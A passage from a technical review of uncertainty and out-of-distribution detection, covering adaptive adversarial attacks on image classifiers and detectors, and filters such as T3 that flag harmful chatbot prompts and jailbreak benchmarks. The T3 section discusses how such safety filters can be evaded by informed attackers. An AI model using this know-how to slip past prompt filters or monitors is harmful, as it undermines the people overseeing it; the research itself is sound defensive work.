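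The choice of which loss to attack probably matters more. Gal and Smith drew a new network at every step to imitate an attack on an infinite ensemble. Their attack carries momentum from step to step, so it combines many networks, but it does so through their separate losses. The label depends on the averaged prediction, which can still favor the correct class when the average loss is high. Suppose nine of ten networks give the correct class a probability of 90% and the tenth gives it almost nothing, say 10⁻¹⁰. The average loss is then 2.4 nats, which looks like a successful attack, but the averaged prediction still gives the correct class 81%, a loss of only 0.21 nats. An attack on the separate losses can keep raising the loss of networks it has already fooled, and Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead.

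The data may also matter. Decoded digits vary in only two ways, so an HMC network could plausibly learn to be uncertain about all other inputs more easily than if it were trained on real handwriting. An attack on the averaged prediction with Manifold MNIST would show how much of the gap comes from the attack's target, but neither paper reports one.

It is also unclear how well Feng and colleagues' HMC represents the posterior. They kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100, and trained on 10,000 images. They report in their appendix that these settings give about 96% accuracy on unattacked digits, but the figure in their results is 99.26%. The network had only about 100,000 weights because HMC is too slow for much larger ones, so this experiment doesn't show how a large network with near-exact inference would behave.

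These results do not contradict the theorem about idealised networks, which does not assume that any real network meets its conditions. A network that confidently mislabels slightly altered images must fail one of those conditions. The results do undermine the claim that HMC comes close to meeting them, since it evidently did not on FashionMNIST.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

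Flagging an attacked image seems easier than labelling it correctly. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr (2022) that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts and correctly labels every ordinary image, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of one. It is then possible to build a classifier that needs no detector and labels every image within ε/2 correctly:

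1. Take the possibly attacked image, which lies within ε/2 of some ordinary image.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the ordinary image is in range.
3. Output the label of the image found. It lies within ε of the ordinary image and the detector accepted it, so its label is correct.

The search would take far too long for the construction to work as a defence in practice, but the construction is useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector that reliably catches changes of 8 brightness levels would imply that a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels exists, and researchers have worked on robust classification for about a decade with limited success. According to Feng and colleagues, only adversarial training has produced robustness that stood up to later testing. If a detector that uses only uncertainty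 appears to do much better than that, it probably has not been tested against a strong enough attack.

### Testing many inputs together

One way around the difficulty is to judge images in groups. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a window of incoming images could have come from the same source as a reference set of ordinary ones. Small signs of an attack can add up over the window, as they do in the typicality test for batches.

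USAD estimates uncertainty from one ordinary classifier, without sampling the network's weights. It measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the group and how they vary when each image receives a little random noise. It combines the two measurements and compares the result with those from random reshufflings of both groups. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level, 5% in the experiments, provided the reference images represent normal use.

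The table gives the share of windows detected when every image in the window is a CIFAR-10 photograph that an attack has changed by up to 4 brightness levels. The adaptive attacks also target the measurement being tested.

| Measurement | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spread of features | Adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
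| Response to noise | Ordinary | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Response to noise | Adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| Both (USAD) | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both (USAD) | Adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The spread of the features detected ordinary attacks perfectly but failed on most windows of ten once the attacker targeted it. Like low entropy, it was a side effect of the attack that an attacked image need not have. The response to noise was harder to suppress. The two measures together did well against these attacks, but a better-designed attack might still succeed, as one did against dropout after Carlini and Wagner's first attempt had failed.

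Detection is much harder when most of the images in a window are ordinary. With larger changes of 8 brightness levels and no attempt at evasion, USAD detected 65% of 50-image windows and 96% of 1,000-image windows when a tenth of the images were attacked. When 2% were attacked, it detected 5% of the smaller windows and 11% of the larger ones, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Halving the attacked share roughly quadruples the data needed, and enlarging the window helps less and less if the reference set stays at 100 images.

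A harmless change in the images can also set off the alarm. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs, the two measurements flagged 8% and 10% of windows instead of the intended 5%. Each alarm covers a whole window, so another method has to find the attacked images in it. Zhou and colleagues suggest passing flagged windows to a detector that examines single images, but they note that one such detector, which uses diffusion models, is vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

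## Unfamiliar and hostile prompts to text, image and video generators

A filter for prompts has less information to use than a filter for small photographs. The training data of a large generator are vast and often secret, so the filter usually cannot compare a prompt with them. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that training also has several stages that use different data, which makes it unclear what counts as in-distribution. Finally, a generator does not choose from a short list of classes, so the filter cannot measure uncertainty over them.

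A detector can use the model's internal representation of the prompt, which can show that the prompt is unfamiliar. It can also generate several outputs from the same prompt and measure how much they differ. Large differences show that the model could answer in several ways, which may happen even when the prompt is familiar.

### Perplexity and distance

Perplexity is a common measure of a language model's confidence. For an output of T tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, …, y_T, generated from a prompt x, it is

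$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\,|\,y_{<t},x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They used PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they had fine-tuned on BBC news. Given articles from CNN, the model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity failed to detect the change of publisher, with an AUROC of 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the model tended to be slightly more confident on them than on BBC articles. Perplexity worked better on text that hardly resembles news, with AUROCs of 0.909 on Reddit stories and 0.851 on chat dialogues.

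Their alternative averages the encoder's final vectors for a document's tokens, fits a Gaussian to these averages for the training documents, and uses the Mahalanobis distance to it. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, this distance had an AUROC of 0.651. Subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text, raised the AUROC to 0.828. The subtraction works like the likelihood ratio with a background model. The same relative distance computed on the generated summaries reached 0.958, and a simple classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web text reached 0.997 on the articles themselves.

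In English–French translation, the relative distance scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine datasets, but only 0.389 on legal text. The legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, which may be why no method detected it as unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues do find that perplexity is a reasonable guide to output quality for familiar prompts. For less familiar prompts, it works much better combined with the relative distance.

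### What an average hides

Averaging the token vectors discards information. Suppose that every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). All the texts average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones:

1. Run the text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and keep the vector z_s of every token.
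2. For each of M learned directions w_j, give token s a weight proportional to exp(β w_j·z_s), and take the weighted average z̄_j. Tokens that point along w_j count for more.
3. Compute the same weighted average μ_j over all the tokens in the training texts.
4. Add up the squared differences along the learned directions:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j\cdot\bar z_j - w_j\cdot\mu_j\right)^2$$

A large d² indicates that a text is unfamiliar. In the example, with a single direction w = (1, 1) and a large β, the weighted average of a familiar text is almost exactly its token at (1, 1). This gives w·z̄ = 2, and the training texts together also give 2. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text give 0, so d² is 0 for familiar texts and 4 for unfamiliar ones.

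Training chooses the directions w_j that minimize d² on familiar texts minus Σ log‖w_j‖², a term that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. When β is 0, all tokens have equal weight. If there are also as many directions as the vectors have coordinates, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives AUROCs for the summarisation model, with BBC articles as the familiar data. The last column is the average share of unfamiliar texts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar texts close to a single point. All the scores except perplexity use the representation of the input.

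| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other publications | Reddit | Dialogues | Unfamiliar texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 63.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 4.7% |

AP-OOD's advantage is almost entirely on news from other publishers, the hardest case. It was trained without unfamiliar text, yet it performed nearly as well as the classifier that Ren and colleagues trained with web text.

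Unfamiliar inputs were much harder to detect in translation. The best version of AP-OOD averaged 0.774 over eight datasets, compared with 0.723 for perplexity, and still accepted 70% of unfamiliar sentences. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is competitive here because a sentence has few valid translations, while an article has many valid summaries. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found that perplexity never exceeded 0.66 for the same pair of languages and a similar model. On documents about information technology, perplexity scored 0.343 in their study and 0.913 in Hofmann and colleagues' study. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for Hofmann and colleagues, which may account for some of the difference.

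### Unsafe prompts as departures from typical ones

Almost any topic is in-distribution for a general chatbot. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the familiar distribution themselves. They collect about 40,000 harmless requests from three public sets of instructions and flag prompts that depart from them. Their method, T3, is based on the idea of the typical set and needs neither examples of harmful prompts nor access to the chatbot's internals.

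Three separate text encoders each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1. T3 then draws a ball around each harmless reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It draws another ball around the new prompt, which reaches to its k nearest neighbours among the prompts under test. Each encoder supplies four features:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies in the ball of any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.
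- Density counts how many reference balls contain the new prompt, with a scaling factor.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single kind of data, turns the resulting twelve numbers into a score. A mixture of Gaussians can be used instead. Because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts under test, the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch.

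The table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of harmless prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity detector, and PolyGuard is a model trained on harmful examples. The first three benchmarks contain offensive or hateful posts and comments, and the rest contain harmful requests and attacks on chatbots.

| Benchmark | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard |
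|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 / 2% | 0.921 / 52% | 0.783 / 53% |
| Davidson | 0.991 / 4% | 0.979 / 11% | 0.879 / 22% |
| CivilComments | 0.968 / 17% | 0.971 / 14% | 0.790 / 54% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 / 17% | 0.790 / 96% | 0.867 / 67% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 / 59% | 0.725 / 95% | 0.860 / 65% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 / 88% | 0.792 / 84% | 0.807 / 73% |
| XSTest | 0.580 / 88% | 0.793 / 74% | 0.801 / 87% |

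Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 raises 37 times fewer false alarms on OffensEval than the best baseline, which they take to be DuoGuard, another safety model. DuoGuard flagged 75% of harmless prompts, but Perspective API flagged 52%, so the real factor is about 26. The factor is three on Davidson, and on CivilComments Perspective API raises fewer false alarms than T3.

T3's success on posts may also be due partly to the test's design. The harmful examples come from each benchmark, but the harmless ones always come from the instruction sets. A detector that recognised the style of an online post would do well even if it ignored the content. The tests in other languages have the same problem. T3 scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic text in 14 languages with only English reference prompts, but these tests would not reveal whether it also flagged every harmless question in German. Adding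 harmless posts and harmless German questions would show whether T3 responds to harmful content or only to style and language.

Some results suggest that T3 responds to more than style. On the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in OR-Bench, the Gaussian version had a false-alarm rate of 22%, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard, a widely used safety model. T3 also detected harmful demands rewritten as a student's innocent questions, with an AUROC of 0.98.

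But an unusual prompt can be harmless, like a request for a sonnet about drainage in Cornish dialect, and a plainly worded request for help with a fraud can look much like an ordinary request for business advice. T3 measures distance from a reference set, so it detects harmful prompts only when they look different from that set. One test used pairs of chatbot answers, treating the response people preferred as familiar and the one they rejected as OOD. The preferred responses also contained abusive language, and every method performed close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the reference set needs careful curation and that borderline prompts need a second system that can reason about intent. Informed attackers are also likely to find harmful prompts that such filters accept.

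T3 is fast enough to run continuously. Checking a chatbot's output every 20 tokens added 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

### The spread of meanings

A chatbot can also give a wrong answer to a typical question. Semantic entropy (Farquhar et al., 2024) is meant to detect such cases. The chatbot answers the same question several times, and two answers go in the same meaning group if a second model judges that each implies the other. The score H is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. If seven of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, H is 0.88 bits. If all ten mean Canberra in different words, H is 0, although an entropy over exact wordings would be high.

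Grouping by meaning is slow. With 32 answers, it takes about a thousand comparisons as well as the 32 generations, which Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, consider too expensive for systems that call a model many times in a row. They train a small network to predict the spread of answers before the model has written any:

1. For each of 4,000 training questions, sample 32 answers and turn each one into a vector z that represents its meaning.
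2. Record the language model's internal vector h at the last token of the question.
3. Train the small network to output, from h alone, a mixture of Gaussians q(z|h) that gives the 32 answer vectors a high density.
4. For a new question, compute q and measure its spread with a form of entropy that has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures:

$$H_2 = -\log\int q(z|h)^2\,dz$$

Earlier one-pass methods predict a single number from h. A semantic entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy would be high, and a correctness probe predicts whether the answer will be right. The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and MMLU includes more reasoning.

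| Method | Answers sampled per question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of answer vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy probe | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic self-distillation | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |

Self-distillation roughly matches the spread of answer vectors it learned to imitate, without sampling any answers. The correctness probe is simpler and predicts errors better on both datasets, but it needs answers labeled as right or wrong.

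Self-distillation's main advantage is that q can also score a particular answer. Its density distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to another question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. So it can detect an answer that doesn't belong to the question, such as one an attacker has planted in a cache, but it is nearly useless for checking whether a plausible answer is correct.

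Sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time, because if all 32 answers are the same mistake, their spread is zero. PEGASUS, for example, summarizes every CNN article with the same copyright notice.

### Unfamiliar prompts and wrong answers

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from hallucination detection, which often tries to identify prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. For example, a question about a minor politician's birthday may be of a very familiar kind, even though the date may not appear in the training data. A simple sum written in an invented spelling may be unfamiliar but still easy to answer. Ambiguity can also raise uncertainty. Phillips and colleagues show that an underspecified question gets a higher entropy than a precise one, and more training data would not necessarily change that.

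Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, connect the two tasks through geometry. At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a vector z and gives each token c in its vocabulary a score w_c·z + b_c. This is a classifier with more than 100,000 classes, so scores from OOD detection for classifiers can apply. One of them measures how far z would have to move before another token became the favourite. For the favourite token ĉ and an alternative c, that distance is at least

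$$D(z,c) = \frac{|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z + b_{\hat c}-b_c|}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|}$$

The detector divides D by the distance from z to the average training vector μ, then averages the result over the most likely alternative tokens and all steps of the answer. A low score suggests an error. For example, suppose μ is 0 and two tokens have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with b equal to 0 for both. For z = (3, 2), D is 0.71 and the score is 0.20. For z = (3, 2.9), where the tokens are nearly tied, the score is 0.02.

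Nobody outside the developer can easily compute μ, because the training data are secret or too large to process. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the token scores vary least, which they can calculate from the model's final layer alone. In models without the terms b_c, that point is zero. A second score measures how closely z aligns with the weights of the highest-scoring token. On commonsense questions, its AUROC was 0.661 with the substitute for μ and 0.628 with an average computed from that dataset's training questions.

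With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 on commonsense questions and 0.76 on each of two sets of mathematical problems. Perplexity scored 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73, and semantic entropy scored 0.61, 0.64 and 0.65. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it used three sampled answers, whereas Phillips and colleagues used 32. It may also struggle with reasoning because two correct solutions can follow different steps. The distance score added less than 1 millisecond to the model's 32 milliseconds per token. Its advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are a few tokens long.

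These experiments measure wrong answers, not unfamiliar prompts, so they show that a tool from OOD detection can be useful for a different task. The score also does not identify the cause of an error. A vector can lie close to a boundary because the model lacks knowledge, the question is ambiguous, or two tokens, such as "big" and "large", would work equally well.

### Prompts for images

Text-to-image models have the same two kinds of uncertainty. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong et al., 2024) gives an example of each. If a user mistypes "fish" as "fis", the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the model may draw a fish or a fist. If a user asks a model trained on ImageNet to draw the Japanese politician Kishida Fumio, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the model has never learned what he looks like.

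The simplest test is to generate two images from the same prompt with different starting noise and compare them. Comparing pixels would be misleading, because swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes many pixels but not what the picture shows. Even comparing content works poorly for a prompt like "an animal", which allows many correct pictures.

Franchi and colleagues therefore compare texts instead of images. Their method, PUNC, generates an image, has a vision-language model describe it, and measures how well the description matches the prompt. Precision falls when the description includes things that are not in the prompt, and recall falls when it omits things that are. They use the two measures to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and report that PUNC outperforms the methods that compare images. PUNC needs only one generated image, whereas an adapted version of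 the reconstruction detector DDPM-OOD needs about 50 times the computation of a single generation.

PUNC's weak point is the vision-language model. If that model doesn't recognise Kishida either, even a perfect portrait would get a poor match. The image model can also fail to follow prompts about familiar concepts, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the prompt was unfamiliar.

*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* estimates epistemic uncertainty in a model's weights, using a Laplace approximation over only the last layer, which holds fewer than 1% of the parameters. The method samples five sets of weights and compares the resulting images using CLIP, an encoder that represents what an image shows. Images with high uncertainty had many visible artefacts, while those with low uncertainty looked like typical examples of their class. But a model can also produce artefacts when generating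 something common in its training data, so a high score is weak evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar.

### Video from an unfamiliar starting picture

Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-Supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning*, tested whether the spread among generated videos reveals an unfamiliar input. They used Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA model that continues a single picture as a video, and fine-tuned it on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. The unfamiliar pictures came from underwater footage, surgery, paintings and close-ups of skin.

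One score compares two videos generated from the same picture with different noise. The other compares one generated video with three versions of it, each made by adding noise at a different strength and then denoising. Both comparisons use vectors from a pretrained video encoder.

Many features of such an encoder have little to do with content, so Pallotta and colleagues learned which ones to keep. They used a text-to-video model to make three videos for each of 200 prompts, half describing everyday scenes and half describing specialised subjects such as microscopy. They selected the features that are similar across videos from the same everyday prompt but differ across videos from the same specialised prompt. For V-JEPA 2.1, one of the two encoders, they kept 329 of 1,024 features. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

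| Encoder | Score | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Two videos | 0.718 | 0.817 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Noise added and removed | 0.755 | 0.897 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Two videos | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Noise added and removed | 0.757 | 0.777 |

The gain is large with V-JEPA and small with VideoMAEv2. Not all of the gain is on unseen subjects, because the specialised prompts included surgery, one of the four test subjects. But the selection also helped with paintings, where V-JEPA's AUROC for the noise score rose from 0.698 to 0.821.

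The best combination still had a false-positive rate of 46% at a true-positive rate of 95%. That is disappointing when the task is to tell a road from a painting, and a driving system would need to notice much subtler changes, such as an unusual vehicle. The experiments compare ways of choosing features, so they don't show whether generating several videos works better than examining the starting picture directly.

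### Targets that no design can reach

In inverse design, the prompt is a list of numbers. These specify the performance an engineer wants, such as the lift and drag of a wing section, and the model generates a shape that should achieve it. The model will produce a shape for any numbers, even ones that violate physical laws. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk, 2026) presents a continuous flow that can give a warning about such inputs.

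The flow starts from random noise z together with the target y*, and training teaches it to end at a design x together with a row of zeros:

$$[z;\,y^*] \rightarrow [x;\,0]$$

For a familiar target, the last coordinates should end very close to zero. The Zero-Deviation score is their squared length, which requires no extra computation. The Self-Consistency score replaces these coordinates with exact zeros, runs the flow backwards from the design, and measures how far the recovered target is from y*. Without the replacement, the invertible flow would always return y*.

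De Campos and colleagues made unfamiliar targets by choosing points slightly outside the training data, 2% to 8% of each label's range away from the nearest example. The table gives AUROCs for detecting them. The ensemble score measures how much five models disagree about the performance of the same design. The AUROC ranges for the mathematical test problem cover different numbers of design parameters.

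| Score | Wing sections | Gas turbine | Mathematical test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Deviation | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Self-Consistency | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51–0.77 |

Disagreement between the five models was the weakest score overall, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85, despite taking five times as much training.

In inverse design, unlike with chatbots and image generators, one can calculate whether an output meets the request. When de Campos and colleagues discarded the 20% of designs with the highest Zero-Deviation, the average error of the rest fell by between 8% and 27%. The errors for the wing sections and turbine are approximate because other neural networks calculated the performance in place of a full simulation.

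A target outside the training data may still be reachable, because the data may lack a design that would achieve it. De Campos and colleagues therefore also tested clearly unphysical wing targets, such as negative drag, and Zero-Deviation detected these with an AUROC above 0.98. For targets just beyond the known designs, an engineer cannot tell from a high score whether the target is impossible or only new.
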